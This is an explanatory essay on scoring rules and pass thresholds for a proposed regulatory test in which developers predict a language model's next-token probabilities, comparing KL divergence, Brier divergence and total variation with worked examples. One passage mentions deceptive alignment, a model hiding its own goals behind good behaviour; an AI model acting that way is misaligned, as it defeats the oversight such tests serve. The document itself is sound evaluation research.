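# Scoring rules and pass thresholds for tests that ask developers to predict a language model's output distributions

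## The proposed test and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions, summarise documents or write software by adding one small piece of text at a time. Developers know how they trained the model, but they only partly understand how it produces its output. Some researchers have therefore suggested a test in which developers must predict what the model will do with a new piece of text before anyone runs it on that text. In the most demanding version, they predict the probability of every possible next piece of text for hundreds of openings they have never seen.

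A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries or more. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tokenizer as translating input words into tokens and output tokens back into words. The prompt is the text that the model has to continue. For any prompt, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, as *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) explains. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and repeats the computation. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a string and a token and returns the probability that the token comes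 next.

Take the prompt "The cat slept on the" and pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Target distribution (p) | Predicted distribution (q) | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| floor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The target model is the model under examination, and the target distribution, p, is the set of probabilities it gives after a prompt. The predictor, which may be a team of people, a written explanation, a program or another model, reports a predicted distribution, q. In this invented case, the predictor ranks the tokens correctly but moves a tenth of the probability from "mat" to "roof". The last column gives the tokens' average frequencies in ordinary text, which anyone could use as a prediction without reading the prompt.

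### Turner's proposal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, published the proposal in June 2023. Turner imagined a developer who claims to know what goals a model has and that it is safe. A sceptic gives the developer a random prompt, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developer predicts that the most likely next token is "unlocked", with probability 0.04, followed by "achieved", with probability 0.015, and so on. Turner thought that being roughly right on hundreds of varied prompts would be strong evidence of real knowledge.

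In the proposed test, a government supplies fresh prompts for each attempt, and developers must state the target model's next-token probabilities without running it. They may use other AI systems as helpers, but only systems whose outputs they can already predict to the same standard. This rule stops them from training a second, similar model and copying its probabilities. In the discussion that followed, Turner granted that the rule needs tightening, since developers might understand each of several helpers but not the combination. Developers pass if their error in log-probability, averaged over the prompts, stays within a fixed tolerance.

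Some of the most important scoring details are in Turner's footnotes. Turner suggested that examiners might grade only the predictions for the most probable tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary. The average could also give more weight to more important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent. Turner noted that the test would favour models with smaller vocabularies. Turner also distinguished the task from guessing the next word of a text, at which language models already seem much better than people. Predicting the model's own probabilities is probably far harder.

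Turner meant the test to be severe. Passing it would probably take serious effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny next to any commercial system. Turner suggested starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it over time. Governments might also require developers to pass at regular points during training. Companies that wanted approval would then have a commercial reason to study their models and build predictable ones. The proposal rested on the belief that nobody can predict a model so precisely without understanding it, which Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disputed.

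Turner's post at first presented a pass as a sufficient condition for deploying a powerful language model. On 26 June 2023 Turner withdrew that claim and described the test as one tool to use alongside licensing, limits on computing power and other evaluations. The test never measured safety itself; Turner agreed that a developer who correctly predicted harmful output would pass. In March 2024 Turner marked the whole post as no longer endorsed, having stopped believing in deceptive alignment from pretrained models, the idea that a model trained to predict text would come to hide goals of its own behind good behaviour. Turner therefore no longer thought it inherently dangerous to train very large models that way. This reason has no bearing on how the test should be scored or whether prediction is a good test of understanding.

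The post gives no exact formula for the error and no number for the tolerance. "Log-probability error" could mean several things, and the same developer could pass under one definition and fail under another. If the target model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the developer predicts one in ten million, the natural logarithms differ by 4.6. They differ by the same amount if the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the developer predicts 0.005. Averaging these differences equally over the vocabulary would mostly measure errors on tokens that the model almost never produces, while weighting each difference by the target probability would barely count those tokens.

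Like Turner, Alan Chan leaves the standard for good performance open in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. The post describes a related test in which a regulator asks developers whether their model will succeed at each of a set of tasks, and supervises them so that they cannot run the model. One suggestion in the post is that developers should out-predict a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size. Yes-or-no questions have a natural baseline, since guessing gets about half of them right, but there is no such baseline for predicting a distribution over a whole vocabulary.

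### Scoring rules and divergences

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a predicted distribution and an outcome into a penalty, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is −log q(y), where q is the predicted distribution and y is the token that came up. The penalty is 0.69 if the prediction gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between q and a forecast that puts 1 on the token that came up and 0 on every other token. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite signs, so higher scores are better.

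A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the predictor reports what it believes. The logarithmic and Brier scores are both proper, and under either one any other report has a higher expected penalty. A penalty of 1 − q(y) is not proper. If the predictor believes the target distribution in the table, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.54, while putting all the probability on "mat" lowers it to 0.40. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and reject it because it rewards such exaggeration.

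Every proper scoring rule brings two further quantities with it. Its entropy is the expected penalty of a perfect prediction, one in which q equals p. This is usually above zero, because even a perfect predictor does not know which token will come up. Its divergence is the extra expected penalty for reporting q when p is true. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states the relation that ties them together:

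expected penalty of q = entropy of p + divergence of q from p

For the logarithmic score and the distributions in the table, the expected penalty is 0.938, the entropy is 0.898 and the divergence is 0.040. More generally a divergence is any measure of how far q lies from p that is zero when they are equal. Three of them matter for the test, each a sum over all tokens:

KL divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

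Brier divergence = Σ (p − q)²

Total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

In the example they come to 0.040, 0.02 and 0.10. Total variation cannot exceed 1 and Brier divergence cannot exceed 2, but Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is infinite if the predictor gives zero probability to a token the target model might produce. The order of p and q matters in the KL formula. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, derive it from the logarithmic score with the target first, as above. Some papers put the forecast first, which would give 0.047 in the example.

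Total variation is the easiest of the three to explain, since it is the share of probability that is in the wrong place. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) uses it to measure a language model's quality by its distance from the true distribution of text. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no proper scoring rule produces total variation, so it can reward a predictor for hiding its doubt. Suppose a predictor gives one candidate for the target distribution a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. The honest report is a mixture of the two in those proportions, and its expected total variation is 0.48 times the distance between the candidates. Reporting only the first candidate lowers this to 0.40 times the distance. Under KL or Brier divergence, the mixture would be the best report.

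### One outcome or a whole distribution

Most of this theory was developed for weather forecasting, where the examiner has less information. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, describes verification as comparing a forecast with an observation of what occurred. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for an afternoon, the examiner can observe whether it rained but not the true probability. The examiner can average the penalties over many days, but cannot tell from the average how much is entropy, because the weather was hard to predict, and how much is divergence, because the forecaster was wrong.

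Meteorologists deal with this by comparing forecasts with a baseline. The working group lists random chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-run record for the place and season), and it defines skill as accuracy relative to such a reference. Gneiting and Raftery give the usual formula:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (ideal score − baseline's score)

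The ideal forecast here is normally one that put all its probability on what happened, so a forecaster who reports honest probabilities for uncertain weather will not reach a skill of 1.

With a language model the examiner runs the target model once on the prompt and reads off the whole of p. There is no need to wait for an outcome. The examiner can compute the entropy and subtract it, and what remains is the divergence, so a perfect prediction scores exactly zero. The skill formula becomes simpler as well, because the ideal score is now zero:

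skill score = 1 − (predictor's average divergence / baseline's average divergence)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the baseline. If the baseline is the average frequencies in the table, its KL divergence from the target distribution is 0.498 and the predictor's skill score is 0.92. The baseline could instead be a reference model, which is another language model whose output serves as the comparison. If the reference model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, its divergence is only 0.012, and the skill score for the same prediction drops to about −2.4.

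Climate research is an intermediate case. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, compared the distributions of yearly maximum temperatures that 15 climate models simulated for Europe from 1961 to 1990 with those from two reconstructions of the actual weather. They recommend divergences derived from proper scoring rules, which rank the models as the raw scores would but always assign zero to a perfect match. The observed distributions were still rough, with thirty yearly values for each place, and the two reconstructions disagreed. Three climate models came about as close to the reconstructions as the reconstructions came to each other, which Thorarinsdottir and colleagues considered the best one could reasonably hope for. Language models have a similar limit. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt can produce slightly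 different output distributions, and the divergence between these is the noise floor. A prediction whose divergence falls below it cannot be distinguished from a perfect one.

But subtracting the entropy does not make all prompts equally hard. After "The capital of France is", a good model will put nearly all its probability on one token, and almost anyone can predict that. The working group makes the same point about weather forecasts, which may be accurate only because the weather was easy to predict. So the examiner knows that a perfect prediction scores zero, but still has to decide how far from zero a passing score can be.

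### The two choices

Anyone who wants to run the test must therefore choose a scoring rule and a threshold for passing.

Supporters of the logarithmic score would use KL divergence, because it is proper and heavily penalizes a predictor for assigning almost no probability to a token the target model does produce. Others prefer bounded scores such as Brier divergence or total variation, which keep a few badly predicted tokens from determining the result. A narrower option, which Turner's footnote allows for, is to grade only the most probable tokens.

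Turner proposed a fixed pass threshold, a maximum average divergence that does not depend on how a baseline scores. Those who follow weather forecasting practice would instead require a minimum skill score against a baseline. Others hold that predictors can be compared only when they use the same amount of computing power, since a predictor with enough of it might come close by imitating the model. Some critics hold that no average score is enough for a pass, because the behaviour that matters most may be too rare to show up in an average.

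## The case for the logarithmic score

KL divergence gives Turner's loose phrase "log-probability error" an exact meaning, and the examiner can average this divergence over the prompts. The argument for this score starts with propriety, which rules out total variation and several other popular measures but not KL or Brier divergence. Supporters of the logarithm choose KL because it has properties that Brier divergence lacks. The most useful of these is a rule that connects errors on single tokens to errors on whole texts.

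### Why honesty matters when the examiner knows p

Propriety matters because the predictor, unlike the examiner, cannot read p from the target model. Developers who have studied a model may still think several target distributions are possible after a given prompt, and they have to turn those beliefs into a single q.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to put figures on the earlier case of a predictor divided 60/40 between two candidates. The predictor is 60% sure that the target model gives all its probability to the first token, so that p = (1, 0), and 40% sure that it gives all of it to the second, so that p = (0, 1). If the predictor reports a probability of r for the first token, the expected penalties are:

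KL divergence: −0.6 log r − 0.4 log(1 − r)

Brier divergence: 1.2(1 − r)² + 0.8r²

Total variation: 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r

| Reported r | KL divergence | Brier divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.80 | 0.40 |

KL and Brier divergence are both lowest when the predictor reports 0.6, its actual degree of belief. Total variation falls linearly as the reported probability r rises, so the predictor does best by reporting 1, and the examiner cannot tell whether it knew the answer or guessed.

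The reason is a general identity. Write m for the average of the candidate distributions, weighted by how likely the predictor thinks each one is. For KL and Brier divergence,

expected divergence of q = expected divergence of m + divergence of q from m

The first term on the right comes from not knowing p, and the predictor cannot reduce it. The second is zero only if q equals m. *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) gives this identity for all Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent at one point, measured at another point. The sum of squared probabilities produces Brier divergence, and the sum of p log p produces KL divergence. Gneiting and Raftery note that with finitely many outcomes and a smooth enough entropy, the divergence of a proper scoring rule is always a Bregman divergence.

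Conversely, according to *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), Bregman divergences are, under mild conditions, the only penalties for which the mean is always the best prediction of an uncertain number. So an examiner who wants developers to report the average of their beliefs has to choose a penalty from this family.

Even a small change to the formula can take a measure out of the family. Some examiners might want to take the square root of the Brier divergence on each prompt, because that gives an ordinary distance. In the example, the expected distance is √2 times the total variation, so the best report is again 1. Examiners therefore have to average before taking any square root. Total variation can't be repaired so easily. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1985 result by Nau which implies that, for continuous distributions, no proper score ranks forecasts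 in the same order as the sum of absolute differences.

Another limit of propriety is that a report of 0.6 is ambiguous. It could mean that the developers expect the target model to choose between the tokens at 60/40, or that they expect it to be certain but do not know which token it will favor. The score separates the two cases after the fact, since the KL divergence is zero if the model is split 60/40 and either 0.51 or 0.92 if it is certain, depending on the token. Developers who hedge over many prompts because they do not know which token the model favors will have a high average error, as they should.

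### Reversing KL divergence

KL divergence has this property only with the target first. If the examiner computes Σ q log(q/p) instead, the best report is a normalised geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the candidate probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to one. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) covers both orders. When the uncertain distribution comes first, the ordinary mean minimises the expected divergence. When it comes second, the predictor has to average the gradients of the convex function that defines the divergence, which are logarithms for KL divergence.

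In the two-token example the reversed divergence is useless, because its expected value is infinite whatever the predictor reports. For a milder case, suppose the predictor is 60% sure that the target model gives a token a probability of 0.5, and 40% sure that it gives the token a probability of one in a million. The mean of these beliefs is 0.30, but the normalised geometric mean is about 0.004, because one very small candidate makes the product small. Reversed KL divergence would therefore reward the predictor for reporting about 0.004, even though the predictor thinks the probability is more likely to be 0.5.

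### When the examiner has only samples

A company might let an examiner see the tokens its model produces but not their probabilities, so the examiner would have to score predictions against a sample. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues studied this problem for climate science, where researchers have only a few decades of observations for each place. They call a divergence k-proper if predicting the true distribution always minimizes the expected divergence between the prediction and the observed frequencies in k draws from that distribution.

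They prove that any divergence derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k. The divergence from the sample equals the average penalty over the k observations minus the sample's entropy. Because the scoring rule is proper, an honest prediction minimizes the expected average penalty, and the sample's entropy does not depend on the prediction.

The 60/40 example is the simplest case of this theorem. Let the target distribution be (0.6, 0.4), and suppose the developers know it exactly. If the examiner draws one token, the observed frequencies will be (1, 0) with probability 0.6 and (0, 1) with probability 0.4, so the expected penalties are those in the table above. Under total variation, the developers would get a lower expected penalty by reporting a probability of 1 for the first token than by honestly reporting 0.6. The total variation between a prediction q and a single sampled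 token y is 1 − q(y), which is the penalty that Gneiting and Raftery reject as the linear score.

Other well-known measures fail in similar ways:

- The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities, and a climate scientist had proposed it for evaluating climate models. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues took an event with a true probability of 0.25 and found that a forecast of 0.10 had a lower expected distance than the truth for samples of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. With one observation the two expected distances are 0.377 and 0.451.
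- The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3, while a forecast of exactly 0.5 has one of 1/4. In simulations, forecasts that were too narrow kept this kind of advantage for samples of up to 25.

Both measures become proper as the sample grows without limit, and an examiner who can read all of p in effect has an unlimited sample. So these failures matter only when the company withholds the probabilities. But giving the examiner more data does not solve the problem in the previous example, where the developers were unsure about p.

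Thorarinsdottir and colleagues name KL divergence as a particularly attractive choice, but the formula they print for it does not match their own definition. They define the divergence of a forecast f from a target g as the expected penalty of f minus the entropy of g. For the logarithmic score the expected penalty is −Σ g log f and the entropy is −Σ g log g, so the difference is

Σ g log(g/f)

with the target first. Their printed formula is Σ f log(f/g), with the forecast first. An examiner who used it on a sample would get an infinite penalty whenever the forecast gave any probability to an outcome missing from the sample. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a few hundred draws, nearly every sensible prediction would have an infinite penalty.

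KL divergence is also the only f-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. The f-divergences are a large family of measures, including total variation and the Hellinger distance, that compare two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. KL is therefore the only choice for someone who wants both a measure based on ratios and honest reports. Brier divergence uses differences instead of ratios, and none of the arguments so far count against it.

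### Locality

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952. Its most distinctive property is locality, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is not local, since it also depends on how the predictor spread the remaining probability over the other outcomes.

*Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) is about scientists who must choose an experiment without a clear idea of what its results will be worth. It shows that choosing the experiment with the greatest expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, provided the utility function is local, which is a reasonable constraint. The key step is a theorem that any smooth scoring rule that is both strictly proper and local must be a constant multiple of the logarithm of the reported probability, plus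 a term that the predictor cannot affect.

Suppose the penalty is a smooth function s, with slope s′, of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that came up. If a predictor who believes p starts from an honest report and moves a tiny amount of probability from token i to token j, the expected penalty changes by p(j)s′(p(j)) − p(i)s′(p(i)) per unit moved. For honest reporting to minimize the expected penalty, this change must be zero for every pair of tokens. Otherwise, the predictor could gain by moving probability one way or the other. So p times s′(p) must be the same constant at every probability, and only a logarithm has a slope proportional to 1/p.

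This needs at least three tokens, a condition that *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states. With two tokens, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every scoring rule is local, including the Brier score.

A blog post about Bernardo's theorem, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, calls locality reasonable but harder to motivate than propriety. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) makes the fullest case for locality by showing what can happen without it. In one example, there are two bell-shaped forecasts, the first centred on −3 and the second on 3 with twice the spread. If the outcome falls below −4, the quadratic score (the Brier score for continuous outcomes) is better for the second forecast, even though that forecast gave the region almost no probability. This happens because the quadratic score includes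 a penalty for concentrating probability, regardless of the outcome, and here the penalty outweighs the first forecast's advantage of being centred closer to the outcome.

The same thing can happen with tokens. A predictor that gives 0.1 to the token that comes up and 0.9 to a single other token gets a Brier score of 1.62. A predictor that gives zero to the token that comes up and spreads its probability evenly over a thousand others gets 1.001. Lower scores are better, so the second predictor wins even though it ruled out the token that came up.

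These cases are less damaging to Brier divergence in the proposed test than they look, because they concern single outcomes and the examiner here averages over the whole of p. Du accepts that the expected quadratic score has a clear meaning as the squared distance from the true distribution, but objects that weather forecasters hardly ever have that distribution, which the examiner of a language model does have. Du also shows that switching scale, for instance from wind speed to wind power, which grows with the cube of wind speed, can change which forecast scores better under a non-local score. This objection does not apply to tokens, which are labels with no scale.

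Locality has a practical use if the examiner can only draw samples. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a local rule as one that evaluates the prediction only at the observed sample. The examiner needs one predicted probability for each sampled token to compute the logarithmic score, but needs the whole predicted distribution to compute the Brier score. The examiner would still have to check that the predicted probabilities sum to one, since otherwise a predictor could report a high probability for every token.

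### What the numbers mean

A KL divergence has a meaning outside the test, which makes it easier to judge whether an error is large. In the earlier example with "mat", "floor" and "roof", the divergence was 0.040. Suppose the target model wrote a long text with those probabilities at every step.

The KL divergence can be interpreted as the extra bits needed to compress text using the developers' prediction instead of the true probabilities. The best code for storing the text gives a token with probability p a length of −log₂ p bits. A code built from the true probabilities would need about 1,295 bits per thousand tokens. One built from the developers' prediction would need about 58 bits more, which is the KL divergence converted to base two and multiplied by a thousand.

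Betting gives the KL divergence a second meaning. Imagine a bookmaker who takes bets on the next token at odds that would be fair if q were right, so a winning one-pound bet on token y pays 1/q(y) pounds. A gambler who knows p splits all their money across the tokens in proportion to p (Kelly betting). Each token multiplies the gambler's money by p(y)/q(y), so the logarithm of that money grows on average by the KL divergence per token. At a divergence of 0.040, the money typically doubles every 17 tokens. Du adds that a bookmaker can have the better non-local score and still expect to lose money to a gambler with the better logarithmic score.

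KL divergence is also the average rate at which evidence builds up that a text came from the target model rather than from the developers' predicted distributions. Each token multiplies the odds by p(y)/q(y). When the model did write the text, the evidence in its favour reaches 100 to 1 after about 115 tokens on average. A regulator might find this the most helpful of the three interpretations, because it translates an abstract error into the length of text needed to tell the prediction from the model.

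Du thinks that non-local scores have no comparably direct interpretation, but cites work by Jose and Winkler that interprets two families of them as profits in certain decision problems. One of those families includes the quadratic score. So the betting argument mainly shows that the logarithm suits a gambler who reinvests everything, and a regulator has no particular reason to think like one. The compression and evidence interpretations do not depend on anyone's attitude to money. None of the three interpretations addresses the objection that the penalty has no upper limit, which is the main argument for bounded scores.

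### From single tokens to whole texts

People who use a language model read whole answers, so developers ultimately need to predict the probability of each possible text. That distribution is far too large to write down, but with KL divergence an examiner can measure the error over whole texts by testing one token at a time.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio between the target's probability for the text and the predicted probability is the sum of the log-ratios at each position. Now average over the texts that the target model writes. At any position, once the preceding tokens are fixed, the average log-ratio for the next token is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This gives the chain rule:

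KL divergence of whole texts = sum over positions of the expected next-token KL divergence, with preceding text written by the target model

If the error is the same 0.040 at every position, it adds up to 0.40 over ten tokens and 40 over a thousand.

Brier divergence has no such rule. In the earlier example it is 0.02 for one token, but only about 0.0002 for a text of ten tokens drawn independently with the same probabilities. The prediction is equally good in both cases, but there are so many possible ten-token texts that each has a tiny probability, and the squares of the tiny differences almost vanish. At the length of a normal answer, the Brier divergence between any two reasonably varied distributions is practically zero. Total variation does somewhat better, since the sum of the expected errors at each position is an upper limit on the error for the whole text, but the actual error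 may be much lower. An examiner can still average either measure over next-token predictions, but the per-token values do not add up to the same measure for the whole answer.

This is the best reason to prefer the logarithmic score in this test. The other arguments either don't rule out Brier divergence or are much weaker when the examiner knows p.

### Where the prompts should come from

The chain rule holds only if the target model wrote the preceding text, so the examiner's choice of prompts matters. The easy method of cutting a few hundred openings out of web pages and asking for the next token after each one would not meet this condition.

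Suppose the target model answers a question 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and the developers predict this split perfectly. Their next-token KL divergence is 0.01 within answers and 2 within refusals. Over the model's own text, the average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.03. If an examiner instead takes openings from the web, and answers and refusals are equally common there, the average is about 1.0, more than thirty times as high. If the two divergences were swapped, the average over the model's own text would be about 2, but the average over web text would still be about 1.0. The web-based test therefore gives the same result for developers who can predict nearly everything the model writes and for developers who can predict almost none of it.

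KL divergence is proper after any prompt, including web text. A test on web text measures how well developers can predict the model's output when it is given other people's writing, which is a real part of its use, for example when someone pastes in an article and asks for a summary. But most of the tokens that a chat assistant produces follow its own earlier tokens, and mid-sentence fragments of web pages are a poor substitute for the assistant's own text.

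The chain rule also doesn't determine how an exchange begins. Somebody has to choose the openings, and people write most of those that a deployed model receives. A sensible test would therefore start with prompts that resemble what users will send, have the target model continue each one, and then test the developers at random positions in the continuations. Each attempt would automatically have fresh material, as Turner wanted. The developers would learn a little about the model's behaviour from seeing the beginning of each answer, but they would still have to predict the next distribution without running the model.

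For the results to add up as the chain rule says, the examiner should pool the tokens from all the continuations and pick positions from the pool. Picking a continuation first and then a position within it would give each token in a short continuation more weight than each token in a long one. The model must also generate the continuations from p, the same distribution the developers are predicting. Many services sharpen the distribution before they pick a token, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and the resulting text will contain different contexts from text drawn from p. The examiner can either turn the sharpening off or ask the developers to predict the sharpened distribution.

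Testing on the model's own output will seldom cover situations that the model seldom reaches, even if they matter a lot. An examiner can add prompts that lead the model into these situations, for example attempts to turn it into an autonomous agent, and let it continue from there. The chain rule applies to each group of prompts separately, so it makes sense to report the average for each one separately.

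## The case for bounded and top-token scores

Because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, one very bad prediction can outweigh hundreds of good ones. Suppose the developers' predictions have a KL divergence of 0.02 on each of 199 prompts. On the 200th, the target model gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that the developers put at one in a billion. The divergence on that prompt is about 18, which raises the average from 0.02 to 0.11 and accounts for more than four-fifths of the total penalty.

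Bounded scores limit how much one prompt can raise the average. Brier divergence cannot exceed 2, so one prompt in a 200-prompt test can add at most 0.01. Total variation is also bounded, but it is improper, so Brier divergence is the main alternative to KL.

A large vocabulary causes a different problem. Suppose the developers predict the leading tokens perfectly and know that the remaining 5% of the probability lies among 50,000 unlikely tokens. They spread that 5% evenly over all 50,000, but the model divides it evenly among only 500 of them. The KL divergence is 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23, almost six times as large as in the example of the sleeping cat. The Brier divergence is about 0.000005.

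Nobody can predict tens of thousands of tokens one by one, and developers probably don't need to in order to understand a model. They could reduce the penalty by spreading the 5% according to average token frequencies, but that takes knowledge of ordinary text rather than of the model.

### Two predictors in opposite order

With four tokens and two predictors, A and B, the choice of score can decide which one wins:

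| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | KL | Brier | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.0367 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0144 | 0.0104 | 0.08 |

B has the lower KL divergence, and A has the lower Brier divergence and total variation. A exactly matches the probabilities of the two most probable tokens but gives the fourth only a hundredth of its true probability. B exactly matches the fourth token's probability but is off by up to eight percentage points on the others.

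In a thousand draws, the model would produce the fourth token about ten times, while A's prediction implies that it would probably not appear at all. B's prediction implies that the first token would appear about 620 times instead of 700. A therefore predicts the model's usual behavior better than B does, but its occasional behavior worse. If the fourth token were the start of a dangerous answer, B's knowledge would matter more, although an examiner could also allow for that by weighting.

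The size of A's mistake matters a great deal under KL divergence. If A had given the fourth token 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the two predictors would have been practically tied. For small errors there is a useful approximation:

KL divergence ≈ ½ Σ (p − q)²/p

So KL divergence is roughly what you get by dividing each squared error in the Brier divergence by the token's true probability, then halving the sum. In the example, an error of a given size adds 70 times as much to KL divergence on the fourth token as on the first. The two measures can therefore rank two predictors differently even when both are nearly perfect.

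Roulston and Smith's *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (2002) connects this difference in weights to the decisions people make with forecasts. A user can pay C for a precaution, such as gritting a road, that avoids a loss L if a bad event happens. To minimize expected loss, the user takes the precaution when the forecast probability of the event is at least C/L. The Brier score matches the average loss over users whose C/L ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score matches the average loss over users whose ratios are concentrated near 0 and 1, with a density proportional to 1/[a(1 − a)], where a is C/L.

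This result is for yes-or-no events, so it applies to one token against all the others. A's error on the fourth token would mislead only users who act at a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01. The Brier score gives these users about 1% of the total weight, while the logarithmic score gives them as much weight as everyone who acts at a probability between 0.01 and 0.5. A regulator who can take a cheap precaution against a very large loss belongs to this group and has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, but someone who mainly wants to know how the model will handle routine work does not.

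### Selten's argument

In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten published a defence of the quadratic score, another name for the Brier score, based on axioms. One of them is neutrality, which Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, describes as a requirement of symmetry. The expected loss from reporting q when p is true must equal the expected loss from reporting p when q is true. Selten proved that the quadratic score is the only one that satisfies it. (Squared differences with a different fixed weight for each token are also symmetric, so the proof needs the further assumption that the score treats all tokens alike.)

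When two theories disagree and one of them is right, the penalty for the wrong one should not depend on which it is. KL divergence fails this requirement, called neutrality. With two possible tokens, predicting 0.0001 for a token whose true probability is 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.036, while predicting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.0001 gives a penalty of 0.009.

Neutrality makes sense for comparing scientific theories on an equal footing, but it is harder to justify in the proposed test, because one distribution belongs to the target model and the other is a guess about it. An examiner might reasonably penalize developers more for being unprepared for something that happens once in a hundred tokens than for expecting something that hardly ever happens.

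Roulston and Smith give an example of how much this asymmetry can matter. The true probability of an event is 0.25, and one forecast puts it at 0.05 while another puts it at 0.475. The first forecast is closer and has the lower Brier divergence, 0.080 against 0.101. But its KL divergence is about twice as high, 0.225 against 0.107, because it understates the event's probability by a factor of five.

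Merkle and Steyvers report in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that Selten also objected to the logarithmic score's infinite penalty, because a forecaster who wrongly gives a probability of 0 or 1 even once can never repair their average score.

### Zeros and smoothing

Roulston and Smith respond that forecasters should not assign zero probability to anything that might happen. They call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Roulston explains in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"* that an infinite penalty means, in the compression interpretation, that the code cannot record the outcome and, in the betting interpretation, that the gambler bet nothing on it and lost everything. The rule suits language models especially well because the formula that turns their scores into probabilities gives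 every token a probability above zero, unless rounding reduces it to zero.

Forecasters can avoid giving any outcome a probability of 0 or 1 by smoothing their predictions. Roulston and Smith used 51 weather simulations to forecast whether the temperature at Heathrow airport would be above average for the time of year. They added an imaginary 52nd simulation, split equally between the two outcomes, so that even when all 51 agreed, the forecast was about 0.99 instead of 1. Up to three days ahead, the average penalty was about 0.63 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone with no forecast.

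For a vocabulary of V tokens, the same method replaces q with

(1 − ε) q + ε/V

where ε is a small share of the probability. If ε is 0.01 and V is 50,000, every token gets at least two in ten million, and the penalty for any single token cannot exceed 15.4. A prediction that was perfect before smoothing ends up with a divergence of at most 0.01, so this is cheap insurance.

But one token can still dominate the divergence after smoothing. If the developers gave zero to a token with a true probability of 0.01, that token would still add about 0.11, several times B's total in the table. Smoothing over a full vocabulary would also barely change A's result, since 0.0001 is already far above the minimum. Roulston and Smith mention that forecasters could use climatology instead of an even split. The equivalent here would be average token frequencies.

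The score stays proper if developers smooth their own predictions before submitting them, but if the examiner adds the uniform share afterwards, developers score best by first subtracting it from their honest prediction. The distortion is small when the share per token is small. With a vocabulary of four tokens, an ε of 0.01 adds 0.0025 to each token, which is enough to reverse the result in the table, lowering A's KL divergence to 0.007 and raising B's to 0.015.

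### Grading only the top tokens

Turner's idea of grading only the most probable tokens would avoid the problem of the huge vocabulary. The examiner runs the target model and picks its k most probable tokens. With k = 2 in the example above, these have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20. The examiner must then decide how to treat the remaining 0.10.

One option is to ignore the probability on other tokens and rescale the graded probabilities, 0.70 and 0.20, to sum to one, which gives 0.78 and 0.22. Suppose a predictor reports half of each, 0.35 and 0.10, and puts the remaining 0.55 on other tokens. Its report also rescales to 0.78 and 0.22, so it gets no penalty even though both of its probabilities are too low by a factor of two.

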